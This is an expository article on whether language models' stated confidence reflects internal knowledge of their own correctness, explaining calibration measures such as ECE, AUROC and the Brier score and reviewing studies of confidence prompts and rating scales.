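# Stated confidence and self-knowledge in language models: what prompting can and cannot elicit

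## Stated confidence, internal knowledge and how the match is measured

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token that could come next. Its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones, so people who rely on the answers want some indication of which to trust. A prompt can ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer, and the number or word it gives is its stated confidence, also called verbalized, verbal or prompted confidence. Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) note in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* that this method requires changing only the prompt, works with models whose internals are not public, and uses a few extra tokens. Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, and Yang and colleagues suspect that differences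 in the wording of the request explain the disagreement.

Suppose someone asks a model which US state produces the most peaches and adds one of the requests from that study, to "provide a confidence score in percentage". The model answers "California" and "90%". California is correct, but it is less clear what the 90% represents.

A stated confidence of 90% could report something like an estimate, inside the network, that the answer is right. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms such an estimate could take: the same token probabilities that produced the answer, or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The number could also be an imitation of people, who write "90% sure" after certain kinds of claim. A model trained to continue human text may do the same without any estimate behind it. Or 90% could be a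 number the model gives out of habit after nearly every answer.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models stated their confidence in multiples of five, mostly between 80% and 100%, much like the percentages in human writing. This pattern could reflect imitation or habit, but it could also reflect a genuine estimate that the model rounds and inflates.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of stated confidence in the training data of 11 models whose training texts are public. For each test question, they retrieved ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence score and the reply to it. They then estimated how strongly each text had influenced the rating, by comparing the change that training on the text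 would cause in the model with the change that would make the rated answer more likely. In OLMo2-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the texts about the subject matter had more influence in only 78 comparisons for every 100 in which the generic confidence texts did. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the figure was 142, so the evidence for imitation is mixed even within one family of models. The ratios hardly changed when the researchers left the stated number out of the calculation (75 and 141). Xia and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that the method does little to explain why a model wrote 90 and not 60.

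### Three claims

Someone who says that a model "knows how sure it is" may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model holds information about its own correctness. Internal knowledge is information in a model's weights and activations (the values the network computes as it processes text), whether or not the output expresses it. The claim is true if something in the activations distinguishes the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong, even if the model states 90% confidence every time.

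A further claim is that a prompt can bring this information out, so that the model's stated confidence rises and falls with its chance of being right. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it knows and does not know, and self-expression, its ability to put its knowledge faithfully into words. The survey cites several cases in which a model had the knowledge internally but failed to express it.

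The most demanding claim is that the internal information causes the report. A faithful readout is a report that comes from the internal state it describes and changes when that state changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls this requirement grounding and adds it to accuracy. His example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the standard design of language models) because it learned to in training, without inspecting its own architecture. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly requires an introspective report to be accurate and causally linked to the state it describes.

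In the peaches example, a model might write "90%" because short trivia questions about US states are usually easy. Over many questions, such ratings could match its accuracy rather well. But anyone who read the question could have made the same guess, and the rating would stay at 90% even if the model's knowledge of the answer were removed. A good match between ratings and accuracy therefore supports the claim about prompts but leaves open the claim about the source of the ratings. To settle the second claim, researchers have to change the model's internal state and check whether the rating changes.

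Stated and internal confidence still diverge in current models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that 30 models stated with the confidence computed from their output probabilities. Item by item, the two were weakly associated on average, though the association was stronger on easier items.

### Other ways to obtain a confidence score

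Researchers can also compute scores without asking the model to describe itself. They use these scores as alternatives to stated confidence and as evidence of what the model holds internally.

*Token confidence* is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, often averaged over the answer's length so that a long answer does not score lower just because it is long. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the peach question. Its sentence naming California had an average log-probability of −0.04 per token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.96.

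*Sampling agreement* measures how often a model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) describes one version, the frequency of the most common answer. GPT-4.1 answered the peach question four times in this way, naming California three times and Georgia once, so the agreement was 0.75.

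A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Here, the property is whether the model's answer will be right. In *Masked by Consensus*, for example, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions to the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

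Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a well-calibrated model rates at 70%, 70% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the *n* answers into groups B₁, B₂ and so on by their confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

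ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 42 of them (70%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

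Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the example has 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which makes 2,244 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 672 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 432, and 1,140 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (672 + 570) / 2,244, or about 0.55, which makes the ratings nearly useless for telling which answers to check.

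A model that gives the same 100 answers but rates each one at 0.66 has an ECE of 0, because 66% of the answers are right, and an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. It would need to know only its average score on this sort of quiz to produce that rating, so good calibration alone does not show self-knowledge. Yang and colleagues likewise note that constant ratings can be perfectly calibrated but "barely informative".

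A model can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it rated every right answer at 0.3 and every wrong one at 0.2, its ECE would be 0.53. This fault is much easier to repair, because anyone with a set of marked answers could relabel 0.3 as 1 and 0.2 as 0. In the original example, the same person could bring the ECE to zero by relabelling 0.9 as 0.7, but no relabelling can separate two answers that the model rated the same.

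Real results show why both measures are needed. Kumaran and colleagues report that the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.12, the same as in the 100-answer example, but an AUROC of 0.71. ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. Some use ten groups of equal size, some use groups that each span an equal range of confidence, and others use different schemes, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

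### The Brier score

A third measure, the Brier score, mixes the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* in each answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a model that always said 0.5 would score 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

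The calibration term is like the ECE with squared gaps. Resolution is the variance of the accuracy across the confidence groups; it is large when high ratings and low ratings go with very different accuracy. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the whole set and has nothing to do with the ratings. The split is exact when all the answers in a group share one rating, as they do here:

| Ratings given to the 100 answers | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
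|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as in the example | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.0240 | 0.0024 | 0.2244 | 0.2460 |
| 0.66 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.2244 | 0.2244 |
| 0.9 relabelled as 0.7, 0.6 kept | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.2244 | 0.2220 |
| 0.3 if right, 0.2 if wrong | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.3370 | 0.2244 | 0.2244 | 0.3370 |

The constant rating gets a better Brier score than the original ratings, even though those carry a little information, and the model that separates right from wrong answers perfectly gets the worst score. The uncertainty term also makes scores hard to compare across sets of questions. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that a low score does not show good calibration and that scores from data with different base rates are not comparable. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence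 scores 0.09 on questions where it is right 90% of the time and 0.25 on questions where it is right half the time.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all trained only to continue text, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

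They began with multiple-choice questions and found that calibration depended heavily on the format. When the prompt displayed lettered options and the model answered with a letter, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to the letters closely matched how often those answers were correct. Calibration was poorer when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model avoided that option, and putting twenty worked examples in the prompt did not help. Calibration was good again when they asked the model whether a single proposed answer was true or false, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. They also briefly examined models further trained on human preferences. These seemed badly calibrated, but flattening their probabilities by the same amount on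 three different tests mostly corrected the problem. Such an external adjustment can improve calibration but cannot create discrimination between correct and incorrect answers.

The true-or-false format led to a measure that they called P(True). The model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters. In the version that Kapikiran and colleagues use,

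P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

P(True) is not a stated confidence because the model never writes the number. Researchers prompt the model for a judgement, as they do when they request a percentage, but they take P(True) from its token probabilities. A model could have an informative P(True) and still write "90%" after every answer.

The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones but clustered near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than options written by people, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

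Performance improved further when the prompt listed five of the model's own sampled answers before asking about one of them. The gain was clear on short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic, and smaller on code and worked solutions to math word problems. Kadavath and colleagues compare the procedure to brainstorming. The list also shows how much the samples agree, so part of the gain may come simply from identifying the most frequent answer.

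These results have only partly carried over to newer models. Kapikiran and colleagues tested five on general, academic and medical questions. Their prompt included no solved examples and asked whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", not only whether it was true. The AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. Showing the model its other candidate answers raised the AUROC in only seven of fifteen comparisons, once by a hundredth of a percentage point. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on the medical questions, P(True) was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while the token probabilities of its sampled answers gave 0.74. Those probabilities therefore carried information about correctness that this prompt did not elicit.

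P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, without reference to any particular answer. To train a model to estimate it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small output unit and trained the whole network to predict the label. They had also considered having the model answer a question about its confidence with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, but in early experiments putting examples in the prompt brought no major gains on new kinds of task, and they set this version aside. P(IK) is therefore evidence about what information a model holds or can learn to signal, but it doesn't show that a prompt can elicit the same thing. Because the training adjusted the whole network,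 it may also have created some of the ability that P(IK) measures.

P(True) and P(IK) also have different targets. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, separate confidence in one response from confidence in the model's capability on a question. If a model gets a question right on half of its attempts, the ideal P(IK) is 0.5, whereas the ideal P(True) for any single attempt is 1 or 0, depending on whether that attempt was correct. A rating of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 when scored against single attempts and 0 when scored against the model's true success rate. In general, the two scores differ by the variance in correctness between attempts.

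Kadavath and colleagues first trained P(IK) on trivia, where it was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It also responded to material that the training had not included. For a question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC on new tasks was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing Python functions, 0.62 for mathematical word problems and 0.61 for filling in the missing last word of a passage. Calibration suffered more than discrimination. In the missing-word task, P(IK) was low for almost every question, and its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.99, but cut the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.04.

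Kadavath and his colleagues themselves raised the main doubt about P(IK), that it might measure only how hard a question is for anyone and not self-knowledge. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data on the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only A got right and 0.41 on those only B got right. Model B's was 0.48 on the questions only B got right and 0.41 on those only A got right. Each model had some information specific to itself, but not much.

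Later work has found similar results. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), the stronger of two models, once trained to predict correctness, predicted the weaker model's correctness better than the weaker model did. Ashuach and colleagues found that, on questions where models disagree, probes on a model's own activations had a modest advantage over probes on another model's activations for factual questions, but no advantage in mathematics.

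## Yang and colleagues' comparison of seventeen prompts

In 2023, two research groups asked chat models how sure they were of their answers and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence was badly overconfident. Yang and colleagues suspected that the wording of the requests explained the apparent conflict, so they tested seventeen wordings on the same set of models and questions.

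### The two earlier studies

Tian and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The companies had trained all five on human preferences, which earlier work suggested makes token probabilities overconfident. The researchers wanted to know whether a prompt could avoid this overconfidence. In their simplest prompt, they asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions based on common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. For comparison, they used the agreement among ten sampled answers to each question, since many of the companies did not release token probabilities.

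They also tried several variants. One requested four guesses with a probability for each. Another had the model choose a phrase such as "almost certain", which the researchers converted into a number in two ways. They used either the values that 123 people had given such phrases in a survey, or the accuracy of the answers that carried each phrase on a separate set of questions. Finally, they rescaled the stated probabilities with a single fitted number, which stretches or squeezes all the ratings without changing their order. GPT-4 had these calibration errors (ECE):

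| Source of the confidence score | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| The same probabilities, rescaled | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.156 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Phrase, valued by the survey | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Phrase, valued by measured accuracy | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

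GPT-4's stated probabilities beat sampling agreement on all three sets, but their error on the misconceptions was still poor, at 0.350. GPT-4 chose markedly less confident phrases on those questions than on the other two sets, but the drop was too small. Claude 1's stated probabilities, by contrast, were worse than sampling agreement on the science questions (0.265 against 0.216) and slightly worse on the misconceptions (0.440 against 0.432).

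Tian and colleagues had already noticed that small changes to the request affected calibration. GPT-3.5's ECE on the science questions was 0.234 when it gave its guess and probability in the same reply, and 0.340 when they asked for the probability in a second turn.

Xiong and colleagues used a plainer request: "Read the question, provide your answer, and your confidence in this answer." They added a note defining confidence as "how likely you think your answer is true". They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and a smaller open model, Vicuna 13B, on eight datasets covering common sense, arithmetic, dates, counting, law and business ethics. GPT-3 did worst, with an average ECE of 0.52 and an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance level. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63.

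For GPT-4, the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Its one-guess ratings in Tian and colleagues' study had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia, but they averaged 0.19 over the three datasets, almost the same as the 0.18 that Xiong and colleagues found. The conclusions differ because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampling agreement, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with perfect calibration. The ECE comparison is rough because Tian and colleagues describe ECE as an average "(squared)" error, and if they did square the gaps, the actual gaps are larger than their figures. For GPT-3.5, the averages do differ, at 0.23 in Tian and colleagues' study and 0.38 in Xiong and colleagues'. This may be partly because Tian and colleagues tested factual recall, whereas Xiong and colleagues included maths problems that GPT-3.5 mostly got wrong when it had to answer without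 working. Its ECE was 0.66 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

Xiong and colleagues also tested a version of the several-guesses prompt on their own questions, which removes the difference in tasks. Over the five datasets on which they compared prompts, GPT-3.5's average ECE was 0.41 with the plain prompt and 0.18 with several guesses, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE to 0.25 but left the AUROC at about 0.56. On GSM8K, that prompt cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.10 while the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. Calibration improved because the model got more answers right, but its ratings became less useful. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 answered 93.6% of the same problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064 even though its ratings could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

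These results suggested that prompt wording matters and that ECE can be lower for reasons other than better self-assessment, but neither group had varied the wording systematically.

### The seventeen prompts

Yang and colleagues first released their study in 2024. The three authors appear on the schedule of *Quantify Uncertainty and Hallucination in Foundation Models*, a workshop held at the machine-learning conference ICLR in Singapore on 27 April 2025. ICLR (2025) describes the workshop as non-archival, so a paper there does not count as a formal publication. This account follows the revised text. Its remarks on how ECE depends on grouping cite a 2025 paper, and its appendix on the Brier score cites a 2026 paper, so Yang and colleagues added at least those passages after the first release.

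Yang and colleagues used ten datasets, including the easy and hard halves of one science test and two versions of TruthfulQA. Eight are multiple-choice with one right option, one is multiple-choice with several right options, and the tenth, TriviaQA, requires a short written answer. The subjects range from school science and trivia to logic and social common sense. The eleven models were Google's Gemma 1.1 (2 and 7 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion), Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (7, 32, 72 and 110 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. With seventeen prompts, that makes 1,870 combinations of dataset, model and prompt.

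Ten of the prompts were their own, five followed Tian and colleagues, and two followed Xiong and colleagues. Most differ from another prompt in one respect:

| What changes | Wordings compared |
|---|---|
| Range of the rating | a percentage; a number "between 0.0 and 1.0"; a letter from A to E; one of five phrases from "very high" to "very low" |
| Confidence or probability | "how confident you are in your answer"; "the probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that your answer is correct" |
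| Description of the rating | none; a note to consider "the task difficulty, your knowledge availability and other sources of uncertainty" |
| Examples | none; one; five |
| Name for the answer | "your answer"; "your best guess" |
| Number of guesses | one; "your 4 best guesses and the probability that each is correct" |
| Reasoning | answer at once; "analyze step by step" first |

The seventeenth prompt, which they call "combo", puts together the probability wording, the longer description, "best guess" and the five examples.

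Some comparisons change more than one thing at once. The basic prompt requests a confidence percentage and its probability version requests a number from 0 to 1, so both the concept and the range differ. The version that requests a *confidence* from 0 to 1 makes a cleaner comparison. The prompts borrowed from the two earlier studies also differ in range, in whether they use "best guess" or "answer", in whether they use "probability" or "confidence", and in the layout of the reply. If one does better, the wording matters, but this comparison alone can't show which words are responsible.

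The longer description also makes it less clear what the model should rate. In two of the three prompts that use it, including the combined one, the model has to give the probability that the answer is "correct or plausible", and the third uses the phrase "correctness or plausibility". A wrong answer can be plausible, so a model following the instruction literally could rate it highly and score worse on calibration.

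### Three measures of reliability

Yang and colleagues measured calibration by computing ECE with twenty groups of answers. In the revised text, they add a version that smooths across the confidence scale, which avoids the arbitrary choice of groups. Because a constant rating can have a perfect ECE, they also introduced two more properties, informativeness and meaningfulness.

Yang and colleagues measure informativeness by the number of different ratings a model uses and by the variance of those ratings. Variance alone does not show that the ratings contain information, since random numbers vary too. They justify the measure with the Brier score. If ratings are perfectly calibrated, their variance equals the score's resolution term (how much accuracy differs between high and low ratings). The argument is sound, but it assumes calibration, which most of the tested ratings lacked.

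Meaningfulness is the degree to which ratings change from one dataset to another. Yang and colleagues compare the ratings on one dataset, D, with the ratings on all the datasets together, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(D) = Σ_c p_D(c) × log( p_D(c) / p_all(c) )

Here p_D(c) is the share of answers in dataset D with rating *c*, and p_all(c) is the share over all datasets. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose a model rates every answer in an easy dataset at 0.9 and every answer in an equally large hard one at 0.6. Each rating then makes up half of the total, and the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, for both datasets. It would also be 0.69 if the model rated the easy dataset at 0.6 and the hard one at 0.9. The measure therefore shows whether ratings differ between datasets, but not whether they are higher for the easier ones. It also doesn't show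 whether a model can distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong within a dataset. Yang and colleagues call the effectiveness of their two new measures debatable.

### How datasets, models and prompts affected the ratings

Average accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the easiest dataset to about 0.5 on the hardest, but confidence stayed high, so calibration error grew as the questions got harder. This held for small and large models. The ratings mostly failed to reflect how difficult a whole dataset was, which should be easier to recognise than which individual answers will be wrong. These results are averaged over all the prompts, so some wordings may have done better.

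Larger models were better calibrated, with an ECE of around 0.1 among those with at least 70 billion parameters. In some families confidence began to fall beyond a certain size, but Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to higher accuracy. A small model that states 0.9 every time and gets 60% of its answers right has an ECE of 0.3. A larger model that also states 0.9 every time but gets 80% right has an ECE of 0.1, even though its stated confidence does no more to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

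The smallest model, Gemma 2B, was almost equally accurate at every confidence rating it gave. Yang and colleagues left it out of their analysis of prompts and grouped the others as three "tiny" models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven "large" ones, from Qwen 32B upwards, including the three from OpenAI.

Yang and colleagues gave both prompts to the same models with the same questions, and the disagreement between the earlier studies reappeared. The one-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues gave better calibrated ratings than the plain prompt from Xiong and colleagues, particularly with large models. The prompts must have caused this difference, but they may not explain all of the original disagreement, because the two groups had also used different tasks and standards of comparison.

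Asking for a probability of being correct instead of a confidence score helped the small models most. Yang and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps people usually write high numbers after "confidence" and a wider range after "probability", and the models reproduce both patterns. More complicated prompts (those with examples, those asking for ranked guesses, and the combined prompt) made the small models' ratings less reliable.

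Large models responded differently. Examples and ranked guesses helped them more than the simple changes did, and the combined prompt worked best, with an average gap of 7% between confidence and accuracy. So no single wording was best in this study, and reusing a prompt tuned on a large model could make a small one less reliable. Xiong and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale. The several-guesses prompt did best on GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 gained most consistently from rating its answer in a separate chat session.

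### Whether better calibration means that the prompt elicited knowledge

Yang and colleagues consider three abilities essential for reliable ratings. A model has to use the full range of scores, understand what the scores mean, and be "self-aware" of what it knows. They conclude that these abilities "can be taught with simple prompt engineering to some extent". Their results support this best for the first ability. The evidence is much weaker for the third, which concerns internal knowledge.

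Yang and colleagues scored only the text that the models wrote. They did not examine activations or compare the ratings with the same models' token probabilities or sampling agreement. Early in the paper, they suggest that stated confidence could be reliable because it draws on "the entire knowledge and capacity of the LLM". Having all its weights available when it writes a rating does not show that a network uses information about its own correctness to choose the number. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) says there is no scientific consensus on the source of stated confidence. It also describes a model that gives one answer with 100% confidence and, on another attempt at the same question, a different answer with 95%. Those two numbers can't both be the model's probabilities for competing answers.

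A prompt can lower the ECE in several ways without eliciting information about individual answers. It can make all the ratings lower, which helps any overconfident model. It can spread the ratings out around the model's average accuracy. It can also improve the answers, because in nearly all of these prompts the model writes its answer and its rating in the same reply.

The first two effects together are enough to produce a figure like 7%. Suppose a model gets 75% of its answers right and rates all of them at 0.95, for an ECE of 0.20. A new prompt leads it to rate a third of its answers at 0.65, a third at 0.75 and a third at 0.85, regardless of which ones are right. Accuracy is 75% in each group, so the ECE falls to (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.067. The variance also rises, and the model uses three distinct ratings instead of one. The new prompt therefore scores much better on calibration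 and informativeness, although the AUROC is still 0.5 and the resolution is still zero.

The combined prompt probably did more than this. With GPT-4o, it visibly separated the ratings of right and wrong answers, which an arbitrary spread of numbers would not do. Yang and colleagues also report resolution, which would stay at zero in the example above. Resolution was generally low because most models bunched their ratings in a narrow range, and the combined prompt raised it only marginally. They take the increase as a sign that the prompt encourages the model to discriminate better. That is reasonable, but the prompt mostly improved the match between overall confidence and overall accuracy. They do not use AUROC, which would have directly measured how well the ratings from each prompt ranked right answers above wrong ones.

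Tian and colleagues' results were similar. When GPT-4 made four guesses instead of one, its ECE on the science questions dropped from 0.201 to 0.056. They also measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones. That score, where higher is better, fell slightly, from 0.843 to 0.815. On the misconception questions, the ECE fell from 0.350 to 0.198 and the score hardly changed (0.622 and 0.619). Rescaling the one-guess probabilities with a single number improved calibration roughly as much as the extra guesses did, and rescaling can't add knowledge. This is even clearer with the phrases, where replacing each phrase's survey value with its measured accuracy cut the ECE on the misconception questions from 0.241 to 0.082 without changing what GPT-4 had written.

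Some evidence suggests that prompting can do more than lower a model's ratings overall. Xiong and colleagues found that requesting several guesses raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on four of five datasets, from 0.57 to 0.74 on questions about dates and from 0.55 to 0.73 on business ethics, though it fell on the maths problems. Lowering all the ratings uniformly could not have produced those gains. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Xiong and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation, that the guesses have to share the available probability, so the top rating falls when a question has several plausible answers but not when it has one obvious answer. In either case, listing guesses would make the ratings reflect something about the particular question that a plain request misses. But the prompt may also change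 which answer the model puts first, so part of the gain could come from a different set of right and wrong answers. To rule that out, researchers would have to fix the answers and vary only the request for a rating.

### What the examples may teach

The five examples in the combined prompt offer another explanation for its success. Each consists of a question, an answer and a score, and Yang and colleagues chose the scores to cover roughly the whole range, so as not to favour any one number:

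| Question | Answer shown | Score |
|---|---|---|
| What a fox was looking for in the forest | pretty flowers | 47% |
| Europe's largest silk producer | "Environment of Italy" | 89% |
| Value of the 5 in 145,826 | 5 thousands | 77% |
| Missing words in a passage on business ethics | a wrong set of words | 24% |
| Why the Moon has no weather | lack of magnetic poles | 8% |

None of the example scores is a multiple of five, and their average is 49%, far below the ratings models usually give. A model that imitated them would give lower, more varied ratings, which by itself would reduce the overconfidence that Yang and colleagues found. This is an inference from the wording of the prompt, because Yang and colleagues did not test what the models learned from the examples.

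The three lowest scores in the examples go to wrong answers, those about the fox, business ethics and the Moon. The place-value answer is right. "Environment of Italy" doesn't make sense as written, which would make its score of 89% strange, but it may be a garbled form of "Italy". If it counts as right, the examples give higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, and a model could learn from them that its ratings should depend on correctness. But the model can't learn from the examples which of its own answers are wrong. At most, they would prompt it to use an estimate it already had.

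Shuffling the scores among the five examples could separate these explanations. If the prompt still worked just as well, the models would be learning only the spread of numbers. If the small gain in resolution disappeared, the link between score and correctness would matter. The one-example prompt provides different evidence because it contains only the fox question, where a wrong answer has a score of 47%. It shows the model a lower number than usual but no contrast between right and wrong.

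### Copied scores, closed questions and older models

Some models copied a score from the examples, Gemma 2B most of all. Yang and colleagues therefore discarded every response to a prompt with examples if its score matched one of the example scores. This removes copies, but it may also remove cases in which a model arrived at an example score, such as 77%, by itself. The filter also meant that they judged the prompts with examples on a different selection of answers from the other prompts. If a model copied mostly when it was unsure, the filter removed hard questions and made the remaining results look better. Anyone who used the combined prompt in practice would still receive the copied scores, and would have to apply the same filter to match the study's conditions.

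All seventeen prompts allow the model to reply "NO ANSWER" if it cannot answer, an option that Tian and colleagues' original prompts did not include. A model that used this option on its hardest questions would look better calibrated on the questions it did answer, so comparisons with the earlier results need some care.

Yang and colleagues needed to mark answers automatically, so they chose questions with objectively correct answers, and nine of their ten datasets are multiple-choice. People also ask models for summaries, advice and long explanations, which can be partly right, and a single confidence rating has no obvious meaning for these. Multiple-choice prompts also list the possible answers, so requesting four guesses, for instance, could have a quite different effect when a model must come up with its own. Yang and colleagues also left out the Falcon and Mistral families because those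 models did not follow the required format, and they do not know how far their findings extend to other families.

All eleven models date from January to July 2024, before companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The ranking of the prompts may well have changed since then, and so may the model size at which complicated prompts begin to help. The tendency to repeat a few high numbers has lasted longer. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé tested Qwen3-32B, a later model from one of the families Yang and colleagues used. On one dataset, it stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%.

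## Experiments that change the scale or wording of the rating

Yang and colleagues compared percentages, decimals, letters and phrases, but several of their prompts differed in more than one way. Later experiments changed one part of the request at a time. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) kept the wording fixed and varied only the scale's two endpoints.

The six main models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 235 and 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test covering 57 academic subjects), the 1,319 maths problems in the GSM8K test set and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the same reply as each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number between two limits. The lower limit always meant "no confidence at all" and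 the upper one "absolute certainty".

### Clustering on round numbers

On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the models gave a few round numbers again and again:

| Model | Commonest rating (share of replies) | Accuracy at that rating | Accuracy overall | Share of the three commonest ratings | Distinct ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
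| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100, meaning absolute certainty, in more than two thirds of its replies, and 79% of those replies were correct. It answered 78% of all the questions correctly, so a user could learn almost nothing about an answer from a rating of 100. The other models' most common ratings were only slightly more informative.

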